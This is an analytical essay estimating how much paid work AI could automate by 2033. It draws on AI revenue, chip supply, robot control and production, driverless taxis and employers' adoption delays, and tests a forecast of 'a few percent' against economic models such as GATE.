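Nobody knows p for the economy as a whole. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI might capture about 10% of the value its products create, and cited an estimate that consumers' gains from AI are worth about ten times what they pay. Both suggest p is near 0.1, but value to users can include more than wages saved. Someone may get a lot of value from a chatbot without ever having considered paying a person to answer the same questions.

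The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index allow a more direct estimate of p. In the July 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, and professionals had charged $633 on average, so p is at most about 0.24 for a project that succeeds. But only 15.8% succeeded, so a client who also had to pay for the failures might spend as much as $950 per usable result, more than the professional's fee. At the 41.3% success rate that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2 in November, the same budget would come to about $360 per usable result, for a p of 0.57. Reliability therefore affects p as much as the price of computing does.

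Competition should push p down over time. Nolan reports that Anthropic lost about $600 million in revenue to price cuts on new models and contractual discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026. Customers paid less for the same work, so revenue grew more slowly than the amount of work did. If AI companies have to keep cutting prices, automation could rise quickly while revenue disappoints investors. A shortage of computing power would push p up, because AI companies could charge close to the wage.

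### Revenue that replaces nobody

Much AI revenue does not come from replacing labour. In 2025, about 75% of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions. Many subscribers use ChatGPT at work, but others want help with homework, recipes or personal problems, and few of them would have hired someone instead. OpenAI's advertising business, which the company says is growing rapidly, replaces even less labour. Advertisers pay OpenAI for people's attention, much as they would pay Google, so advertising adds to AI revenue without AI doing any more work.

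AI companies can also earn revenue from augmentation. Epoch AI roughly estimated what near-term products could earn by assuming that tasks people can do remotely make up about 20% of world GDP, or $22 trillion, and that AI would make people 10% more productive at them. The productivity gain would be worth $2.2 trillion, and an AI company that captured a tenth of it would earn $220 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together already earn more than half that much, and all of that revenue could in principle come from helping people who still do every task themselves. Some employers would respond by hiring fewer people, but they would be replacing workers with other, faster workers.

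New work can distort the conversion from revenue to replaced labour even more. In the earlier example of drafting documents, AI companies charged a hundredth of the old cost and earned 0.24% of GDP. Dividing that revenue by p = 0.01 suggests that AI replaced labour worth 24% of GDP. This is ten times the true figure, because nine out of ten documents would not have existed without AI and so replaced no paid work. The same may already be happening in software, as people ask agents for small programs that they would never have paid a programmer to write.

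When one AI company sells to another, adding up their revenues can count the same money twice. If a company that makes a coding tool collects $100 from its users and pays $70 of that to Anthropic, the two companies' revenues add up to $170, although users spent only $100. You and Bye cite an estimate by Exponential View, a research and newsletter business, that counts such money once and puts the revenue of the whole generative AI industry at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Adding up only OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues avoids most of the double counting, but some of their customers are start-ups that spend investors' money on AI to build products nobody has bought yet.

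It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's revenue this affects. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that 79% of third-quarter revenue came from customers outside the five largest, so those five paid about $3.6 billion. But according to Ehsan, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, which suggests that most of the growth no longer depends on a few technology firms.

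Suppose, as a guess, that 40% of AI revenue pays for AI to do work that people used to be paid for, and that p is 0.2. Revenue of 1% of GDP would then mean that AI has automated about 3% of paid work. Revenue of 3% of GDP would mean 10%, and revenue of 10% of GDP would mean 33%. The slower of the two slowdown paths above leads to about 3% of paid work being automated, and the faster one leads to about 8%. Today's revenue would correspond to about 0.4% of the world's paid work. That is below the roughly 1% that Korinek and colleagues estimated for mid-2026, but their figure probably describes the US better than the world, and American firms bought AI early and heavily.

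So Hilton's "few percent" is consistent with the revenue evidence only if revenue growth soon falls to roughly 40% a year. If growth averages 60%, the share automated would be about three times as high, unless p rises or a larger part of the revenue comes from advertising, augmentation and new work.

Some automation also doesn't show up in AI companies' revenues. An employer can download a model such as Amazon's Ergo and run it on its own computers without paying an AI company for each task. AI companies' revenues could level off at 2% or 3% of GDP while the share of work that AI does keeps rising, as happened with spending on computers.

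## How many AI workers the available chips could run

Even an employer who runs a downloaded model needs chips. However capable AI becomes, it can automate only as much work as there is inference compute to run it. The limit is

AI workers = computing power available for inference / computing power one worker-equivalent uses

A worker-equivalent is enough AI to match one person's working day, on tasks that AI is able to do.

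Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates how many AI workers OpenAI's chips could run in the autumn of 2025. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference. Epoch AI used that figure and ChatGPT's message traffic to estimate that GPT-5 produced 19 trillion tokens a day.

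The computing power needed per worker is harder to estimate. A person thinks at roughly 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and at that rate OpenAI's chips could run 80 million AI workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a programmer an hour. At eight such tasks a day, the same chips could run 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the chips' total computing power by an estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000.

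### Chips, spending and commitments

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total had tripled in a year. Epoch AI reports that the computing power companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, roughly 40 million H100-equivalents are running now.

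The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power because newer chips are much better at moving data in and out of memory. An agent's speed depends heavily on this, since it rereads long files and histories as it works. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) expected the hyperscalers, the giant technology companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, to make nearly $700 billion in capital investments in 2026. Their spending has been growing by about 70% a year, which implies around $410 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending, including that of other investors, to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output. Demand still exceeded supply, and the hourly price of renting a chip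 rose by about 30% in early 2026.

Anthropic has contracted for a large amount of this capacity. In April 2026 it signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, which will come online over several years, and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier. It also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The rent is up to $15 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing.

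### The count at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast the world's Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation, could run the open model Kimi K2.6. This model is about as capable as GPT-5, so it is reasonable to combine its speed with GPT-5's token use. The Blackwell chips that existed at the end of 2025 could produce 6 billion output tokens a second if every request contained 25,000 tokens of background for each 1,000 tokens of output, which is typical of coding agents. With 128,000 tokens of background, they could produce only 500 million a second.

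Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI expects inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. Not all of it can go to inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research, including training. Applying that split to the whole world gives:

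| | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output tokens per second, Blackwell chips, end of 2025 | 0.5 billion | 6 billion |
| All chips, end of 2026 | 4.3 billion | 51 billion |
| Tokens per day from the half used for inference | 180 trillion | 2,200 trillion |
| Tokens one worker-equivalent uses per day | 8 million | 800,000 |
| AI workers | 23 million | 2.8 billion |

Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that there are roughly 1 billion knowledge workers worldwide, so the range runs from about 2% of that number to nearly three times it. Milkweed also estimates that half an hour on an H100 can replace an hour of expert work. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents running day and night could do the work of 120 million eight-hour jobs, which is well within the range.

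If office work earns about half of all wages, as Jones and Tonetti assume for cognitive work, the low case has enough chips to automate around 1% of the world's paid work. AI may already be doing close to that much. In the low case, then, the supply of chips is already limiting automation, which is consistent with the rise in chip rental prices.

A lot of capacity also goes to helping people who still do their own jobs. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. Helping one engineer can take as much computing power as running one worker-equivalent. Epoch AI calculates that if all the software engineers who use AI daily used it this heavily, they would need between 200 million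 and 4 billion tokens a second. The upper figure is almost all the tokens the world's chips can produce in the low case, including the half that goes to research.

### Power, manufacturing and finance to 2033

The supply of AI chips cannot keep growing at its recent rate of 2.5-fold a year until 2033. Seven years of that growth would multiply it by about 600. The chips have become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to nearly double every year, reaching about $100 trillion, most of today's world economy.

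Finance is likely to be the first obstacle. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the group would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building.

Manufacturing seems more flexible, at least in the short run. Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes with Google doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose only 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to a more powerful design. Such switches don't happen every quarter, and new chip factories take years to build.

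Suppose AI capital spending stays at $1 trillion a year, the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing by 30% a year, and each chip lasts five years. The world would then have about 12 times as much AI computing power at the end of 2033 as it has now. If spending instead rises steadily to $5 trillion in 2033, or about 4% of today's world output, the world would have about 45 times as much. Sevilla and Edelman thought it plausible that yearly spending would reach the trillions by around 2030.

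| | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI workers, end of 2026 | 23 million | 2.8 billion |
| Growth in computing power by the end of 2033 | 12-fold | 45-fold |
| AI workers, end of 2033 | 280 million | 125 billion |
| Share of 1 billion office workers | 28% | 125 times as many |

Both columns assume that a worker-equivalent will need as much computing power in 2033 as it does today. Even in the low case, AI could do around 14% of the world's paid work, several times Hilton's "few percent".

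The larger build-out is doubtful because of the electricity it would need. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at that ratio today's 40 million would need about 45 gigawatts. OpenAI's computing power per watt has been improving by about a third a year. If the whole industry improves at that rate, flat spending would require about 130 gigawatts in 2033 and the fivefold rise about 400, which is not far below the average electricity use of the United States. But a power shortage would hardly matter in the high case, which would still have more AI workers than there are office workers even with no new chips after 2026.

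### Expensive agents and cheap models

The computing power that one worker-equivalent uses is a much larger source of uncertainty than the number of chips, and it could rise or fall substantially by 2033.

Agents that work for hours can use a lot of computing power. The investor Tunguz notes that, in OpenAI's figures for its own researchers, a 40-fold increase in spending on computing bought only three times as many hours of work. That is about 13 times as much computing power per hour of work. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene. If every AI worker in 2033 needed 13 times as much computing power as in the low case, the chips could run only about 21 million AI workers, enough for around 1% of the world's paid work. On this assumption, Hilton's figure would hold even if AI could do every office job.

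OpenAI's researchers are unusual users, though. They don't pay market prices for their own company's models, and an extra hour of progress on AI research is worth far more to OpenAI than an extra hour of bookkeeping is to most firms. Another company whose costs rose like this would probably stop using the agent for most work.

But the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance keeps falling. Epoch AI finds that it has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Kimi K2.6 roughly matched GPT-5's score less than a year after GPT-5's release. It cost $4 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.5, the leading model at the time, cost about $30.

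Part of that price drop comes from better chips and lower profit margins, so the computing power needed must have fallen more slowly than the price. A more cautious assumption, used in Epoch AI's model of the economy and mentioned in a review by Golub, is that software efficiency doubles about every 16 months. Over seven years, that would cut the computing power per worker by a factor of about 38. The low case would rise from 280 million AI workers to more than 10 billion, or to about 800 million if each agent also needed 13 times as much computing power.

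When models get cheaper, customers may spend the savings on better models or longer tasks, so lower prices do not always free up chips. Axios reports that the cost of computing has fallen sharply while usage has grown even faster. Epoch AI found demand for tokens growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply. Shortages of the newest models could therefore last for years, while older models become cheap enough for routine office work.

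Chip supply probably won't limit automation to a few percent in 2033. It would do so only if the AI that employers want stayed expensive for seven years, and no earlier level of AI performance has stayed expensive that long. A chip shortage could still delay automation for a year or two after AI first becomes able to do a job.

### Growth through investment

Revenue from existing chips helps pay for more chips, which bring in more revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's computing bill equaled more than half of its revenue. This loop can run with people doing all the research, so it belongs in Hilton's forecast.

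Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, built Epoch AI's model of this loop for the whole world economy. Each turn has four steps:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research on better hardware and software. Together these determine "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.
2. Training larger models on more effective compute raises the fraction of tasks that AI can do.
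3. The remaining effective compute runs AI workers on those tasks, using the same formula as above.
4. Output rises, and part of it goes into the next round of investment.

For a task *i* that AI can do, total labour is Lᵢ + Nᵢ, where Lᵢ is the number of people and Nᵢ the number of AI workers. For other tasks it is just Lᵢ. GATE combines the tasks as weak links, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 in its default settings. This makes a missing task somewhat easier to work around than in Jones and Tonetti's preferred version, which uses 0.3.

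In GATE, AI can also do tasks slightly beyond its training if it gets extra inference compute. The extra compute needed grows with the gap between the training a task requires and the largest training run so far. A newly automatable task is therefore expensive at first and gets cheaper as models grow. This is one way agents could be costly even while prices fall.

The model's projections are extreme. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that under the default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, and the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion. Growth passes 20% a year when AI can do about 30% of tasks. With three factors that slow growth included (cautious investors, benefits that AI companies cannot capture, and displaced workers who never find other work), growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. The 30% and 40%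 figures count tasks AI can do, so they are closer to exposure than to the share of tasks automated.

Potlogea and Ho themselves consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on its assumptions, not as forecasts. But investment has moved in the direction GATE suggests. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the paper, said that computing investment might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, which implies a starting level of around 0.2%. The figure for 2026 is almost 1%, so the share has risen about fivefold but is still a small fraction of the model's recommended level.

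In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast published by Empiricrafting, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of such growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Their most damaging objection is to the second step, where GATE converts effective compute into automated tasks using an S-shaped curve that Benzell thinks nothing in particular justifies. They also object to using a single elasticity for every pair of tasks, such as trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Fradkin points out that AI writes their podcast's transcripts, but without AI there would probably be no transcripts, so automating this task replaced nobody.

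Golub, who also reviewed the model as an economist, praises its treatment of hardware and software but doubts that the relationship between people and AI will stay fixed as AI improves. An AI that starts as an assistant to experienced staff might later supervise or replace them. GATE also assumes that a single planner chooses all investment for everyone's benefit, whereas real companies invest only if they expect to profit. This assumption probably explains much of the $25 trillion.

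The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks GATE is too cautious because it in effect ignores what superhuman AI could do for research and building chip factories. This is a serious objection to GATE as a general forecast, but the omission makes the model more useful for testing Hilton's, which excludes the same effects. Even without them, GATE produces rapid growth whenever enough computing power makes enough tasks automatable.

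Computing power alone may not be enough to automate a large part of the economy. In GATE, AI can take over physical work, like any other kind, once it has enough computing power, but Epoch AI acknowledges that AI will probably also need robots and other equipment to do it.

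## Physical and in-person work

Robots matter to Hilton's forecast only if software can't do enough paid work without them. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, classified every US occupation by whether it could be done entirely from home. They found that 37% of jobs could. Those jobs pay more than average, so they account for 46% of all wages. Dingel and Neiman see the 37% as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* Poorer countries have a smaller share of such jobs.

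Most other measures leave software more room. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, collect several for the US:

| What counts as out of software's reach | Out of reach | Within reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs that people cannot do entirely from home (Dingel and Neiman) | 54% of wages | 46% |
| Workers who could not telework at the height of the pandemic | 40% of workers | 60% |
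| Workers who do not use a keyboard | 34% of workers | 66% |
| Manual occupations | 30% of earnings | 70% |

The last two rows overstate how much work software could do. Surgeons and schoolteachers use keyboards and don't have manual occupations, but they have to be in the room, so Kording and Marinescu class their work as physical. Dingel and Neiman's test understates it, because it excludes a nurse's whole job even though nurses spend part of the day typing notes. If a fifth of the pay in the jobs it excludes is for paperwork, software could do work that earns 46% + 0.2 × 54%, or about 57%, of wages.

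"A few percent" is well within all of these limits. To automate 3% of paid work, AI would have to do about 7% of the work in jobs that people can do from home, and to automate 5%, it would have to do 11%. Even 10% growth a year might be possible without robots. In the earlier example with free AI, automating 21% of all work was enough for that if ordinary growth continued, and that is a little under half of the work in these jobs. But to automate 60% of paid work, AI would have to do all the work in these jobs and about a quarter of all other work.

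### Controlling a robot

Factory robots have been strong and precise for decades, but they mostly repeat programmed movements. To work in a kitchen or a warehouse, a robot needs control software that can deal with unfamiliar objects. General language models have recently become surprisingly good at controlling robots in this way. The model processes camera images, selects a movement, sends the command to the robot, and repeats the process with new images.

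In September 2026, independent evaluators gave GPT-6 Astra a real robot arm. It put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but solved a precision puzzle only twice (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*). Two months later, the robotics company XDOF had its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, control a real two-armed robot on 16 harder tasks, repeating each one 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra (量子位, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*). It tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Success rates still fall sharply when a task involves tools, soft objects or complicated contact.

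Scores are higher in simulation. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites Anthropic's result of 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on simulated two-arm tasks, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. A simulated towel is easier to handle than a real one, so these scores are a poor guide to what a robot could do in a laundry.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot-control tests into one index. On the five tests it has tracked longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from excitement about the market, but XDOF's tests show a similar jump. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

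Astra's skill at robotics is evidence against Hilton's view that skills transfer poorly. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, links this skill to Astra's spatial reasoning, which OpenAI had shown with 3D models of a house and a car transmission. An OpenAI employee then gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and by its fifth version it had painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge.

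Most real-robot tasks remain unsolved, though, and the robots are slow. Playground projects that if progress continues at the pace of recent months, the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test within a year. Each task would take minutes and cost about $12. That would still be too expensive for most employers, since a person paid $24 an hour who does such a task in two minutes costs 80 cents.

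A language model can avoid this cost by training a smaller, faster controller and then leaving the robot to run it. Feng (2026), in *Cléo*, describes an agent that works this way:

1. It builds a simulated version of the task.
2. It generates practice data in the simulation.
3. It trains a controller on the data.
4. It repeats the process until the controller works on a real robot.

Nobody has to demonstrate the task first. The slow reasoning happens once, during development, so its cost could be spread over thousands of robots.

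Models have also become much faster at ordinary robot programming. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't connect to a four-legged robot on its own. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that Opus 4.7 did everything the human teams had done, about 20 times faster than the fastest team. The teams were made up of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise, so professionals would have been harder to beat.

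### Making the robots

Humanoid robots are the obvious hardware for this software because they fit into buildings designed for people. Estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's count of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives the research firm IDC's figure of nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000.

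Humanoid robot shipments kept growing over the summer. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research's estimate of more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, which brought the year's total past 38,000. But few of these robots seem to be replacing workers. Most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve people in amusement parks, shops and other public places, according to 第一财经's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026). Factories are still using humanoids on trial lines.

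Price is probably not the main obstacle. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped 9,700 humanoids and had revenue of nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026. That is at most about $31,000 per robot, less than a year's pay for most American workers, so a robot that could do a warehouse job properly would pay for itself quickly.

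Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million in use and more than 600,000 installed in 2025. It forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of only about 7% a year. Most of these robots would have replaced workers even without recent progress in AI.

Cheaper hardware hasn't led to explosive growth either. Kording and Marinescu note that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, though the decline has slowed. The buyer also needs grippers, safety barriers, sensors and someone to program the robot for its job, which often cost more in total than the robot itself. General control software could cut the programming cost a lot, but a factory would still have to rearrange its production line.

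### From demonstration to service

Driverless taxis are the best-documented case of AI taking over a physical job in public. Google began its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. In 2015 a blind man rode alone in one of its cars on public roads in Austin, Texas. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public five years after that demonstration, in 2020, but only in Phoenix, where conditions were favourable.

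Waymo grew slowly at first, then quickly. By September 2026 it was open to riders in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, eleven years after the ride in Austin, it had roughly 4,000 cars. It reportedly plans to expand to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

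Driverless taxis still replace very little human work. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September. If a driver completes two rides an hour, that is the work of about 4,500 full-time drivers, in a state with around 18 million workers. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

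Safety approval explains part of the delay. California requires permits from two agencies, and a company can lose them after a single accident. In October 2023, the state suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the service about a year later.

Warehouse robots should take less time to deploy than self-driving cars have. They can stop when something goes wrong, and they work among trained staff instead of strangers. They also start with better AI than Waymo had in 2015. Home care will probably take longer, as driving has, because a robot might have to lift a frail person out of bed.

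### Intelligence saturation

If AI automates office work years before physical work, the economy could end up with almost unlimited plans and designs but too few people and machines to carry them out. Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, call this intelligence saturation. In Penn Today, Kording gives the example of restacking books on a table. A cleverer person might do it faster, but moving the books by hand always takes some minimum time.

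Their model divides the economy into physical output P and intelligence output I, and combines them with the weak-links formula:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is total output, τ is the weight on physical output, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors. Kording and Marinescu set σ to 0.6, so ρ is −2/3. As AI makes I larger, I^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P. Only more physical output can raise that limit.

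Suppose P and I both start at 1 and the physical sector earns half of all income, so τ is 0.5. Unlimited intelligence raises output to 0.5^(−1.5), or about 2.8 times its starting level. Displaced office workers can raise it further by moving into physical work. If the number of physical workers doubles but the amount of equipment stays the same, and wages are 60% of the physical sector's costs, P rises by about 46% and output reaches 4.1 times its starting level.

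In the baseline simulation, wages first rise because abundant intelligence makes every remaining worker more productive. They later fall as displaced workers crowd into the physical sector.

Saturation does not limit the share of the economy that AI automates, since AI could be doing every office task in an economy that had stopped growing. Growth could also exceed Hilton's 10% a year before saturation. If output rose to 2.8 times its starting level in seven years, it would grow by an average of 16% a year.

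The result depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for these two sectors:

| Elasticity σ | Highest output with unlimited intelligence |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times the starting level |
| 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Kording and Marinescu took their 0.6 from estimates of how easily US manufacturers substitute between machines and workers, treating machines as the physical input and workers as the intelligent one. The analogy is weak because factory workers lift and assemble things as well as think.

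There is better evidence that σ is below 1. School districts that taught online during the pandemic had significantly worse results, although the lessons were much the same. Computers added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at their peak, even though their price fell enormously. Dingel and Neiman, writing for the economics network CEPR, also expect important complementarities between remote and in-person jobs. But people sometimes replace physical work with information. A video call can replace a business trip, and an online shop needs no sales assistants. AI will probably find more such substitutes, which would raise σ over time.

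Kording and Marinescu's assumption that physical work stays scarce is more doubtful. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computing power can eventually do all valuable work. In his model, the economy then automates every bottleneck, and growth follows the supply of computing power. Recent progress in robot control makes this more believable in the long run. Through 2033, however, Kording and Marinescu's assumption seems closer to the truth, because even perfect control software would need millions of robots that nobody has built yet.

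### How much could arrive by 2033

AI could also speed up the building of robots. Astra can already draw a car transmission, and agents like Cléo can develop controllers without waiting for human demonstrations. Cléo is a borderline case for Hilton's forecast, because an AI that trains another AI is doing a small piece of AI research. But engineers also have to test the designs, and finding out whether a robot hand survives a year of use takes close to a year.

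Car factories could switch to making robots, since carmakers already buy motors, batteries and sensors in huge numbers. The best precedent is the Second World War, when American carmakers stopped making civilian cars and helped to build aircraft. US production of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944. Output doubled about once a year on average, but it grew faster early on and rose only about 12% in the last year, even though the government was paying for almost anything the factories could produce.

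Shipments of humanoid robots should reach about 55,000 in 2026. The table shows what the results of different growth rates would be, on the generous assumptions that no robot wears out and that each works two shifts, doing the work of two people. For comparison, the world has about 3.5 billion workers.

| Growth in shipments | Shipments in 2033 | Robots built by the end of 2033 | Share of the world's workers replaced |
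| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% a year | 0.9 million | 2.7 million | 0.2% |
| Doubling every year | 7 million | 14 million | 0.8% |
| Tripling every year | 120 million | 180 million | 10% |

Employers will buy robots first where wages are high, so the shares of wages could be about twice as large. Doubling production every year looks affordable, since the seven million robots made in 2033 would cost $210 billion at $30,000 each, roughly what Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026. Tripling it every year would mean making more humanoids in 2033 than the world now makes cars, at a cost of $3.6 trillion. Production is currently growing faster than that, but from a very small base, and the growth depends on customers who want robots to entertain visitors.

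Driving may change sooner than other physical work. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars in 2027 and its fleet then grows by 50% a year, it will have about 230,000 in 2033. If each car does the work of two and a half full-time drivers, the fleet could do the work of about 0.4% of American workers. If the fleet instead doubled every year, that share would reach 2%, close to the share of American workers who drive for a living. Some of the rides would replace people driving themselves rather than paid drivers.

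Physical work will therefore probably add only 1 or 2 percentage points to the share of the world's paid work that AI automates by 2033. Adding 10 points would require robots reliable enough for ordinary jobs by about 2028, followed by a faster industrial build-up than that of the Second World War.

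## How fast employers adopt AI, and what labour statistics show

An AI agent is available to every employer on the day of its release, unlike a robot, which manufacturers have to build first. Employers still take months or years to hand work over to an agent, and many stop before they finish.

### From a capable model to a task handed over

Suppose an insurer wants AI to settle small claims for damaged phones. It would go through roughly these steps:

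1. Staff try the AI on old claims and compare its decisions with their own.
2. Engineers integrate it with the policy records, the payment system and customers' emails, and decide what it may read and change.
3. Managers redesign the work around it. They rewrite the claim form, choose which claims still go to a person, and decide who hears complaints.
4. Lawyers work out who is liable for a wrongful refusal, and a regulator may insist that a person review each one.
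5. The insurer dismisses claims handlers, moves them to other work, or stops replacing those who leave.

AI has automated the work once it settles claims without a handler, which happens before the fifth step. If the insurer is growing, it may keep all its handlers and give them harder claims. Job figures therefore tend to show automation late. They can also show it too early, when employers stop hiring because they expect AI to take over work it can't do yet.

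*The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports that companies wanted AI to act without human intervention in only 22% of their projects. In another 31%, they wanted AI to recommend an action and a person to decide, which is augmentation. Companies said that 37% of the AI initiatives they had launched in the past year were live and delivering value. If 22% of these successful initiatives also aimed for AI to act without human intervention, about 8% of all initiatives led within a year to AI doing something useful on its own.

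How long the fourth step takes depends on how much harm a mistake could do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, although the airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers. An airline can afford to pay a few hundred dollars occasionally, but a hospital's mistakes can do much more harm, so it will want a doctor to check the AI's work for longer.

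Some jobs remain after all five steps. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that customers may want to deal with a person, and that lower costs may raise demand enough for an industry to hire more people. In the second case, employment would grow even as AI automated tasks.

### Electricity, computers and AI agents

Older technologies took decades to change the economy. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* The microprocessor appeared in 1971, but computers had no visible effect on productivity statistics until the mid-1990s.

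When factories adopted electricity, redesigning them was the slow part. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order the work was done, which often required a new building.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread at a similar pace. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat progress in models, the building of useful products and adoption as separate processes. Models can improve within months, but people and organisations change their habits slowly, however good the models are. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes endanger people. They also distrust comparisons of how quickly people first tried AI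 and other technologies, because these count someone who asks a chatbot one question a week as a user.

The usual reply is that employers don't need new buildings to use an agent, because it is delivered over the internet and runs on computers they already have. It can also do part of the integration, by writing the code that links two systems or by operating old software through the screen as a clerk would. Inference Magazine expected most deployment difficulties to shrink as models became able to work on their own for longer, although people would still have to accept liability for what the models do.

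This reply is most convincing about the second step. If integration takes ten months of a two-year project and agents cut that to one month, the project still takes fifteen months. Agents may shorten the trial too, but they can't make a regulator decide sooner or persuade a manager to give up half a department.

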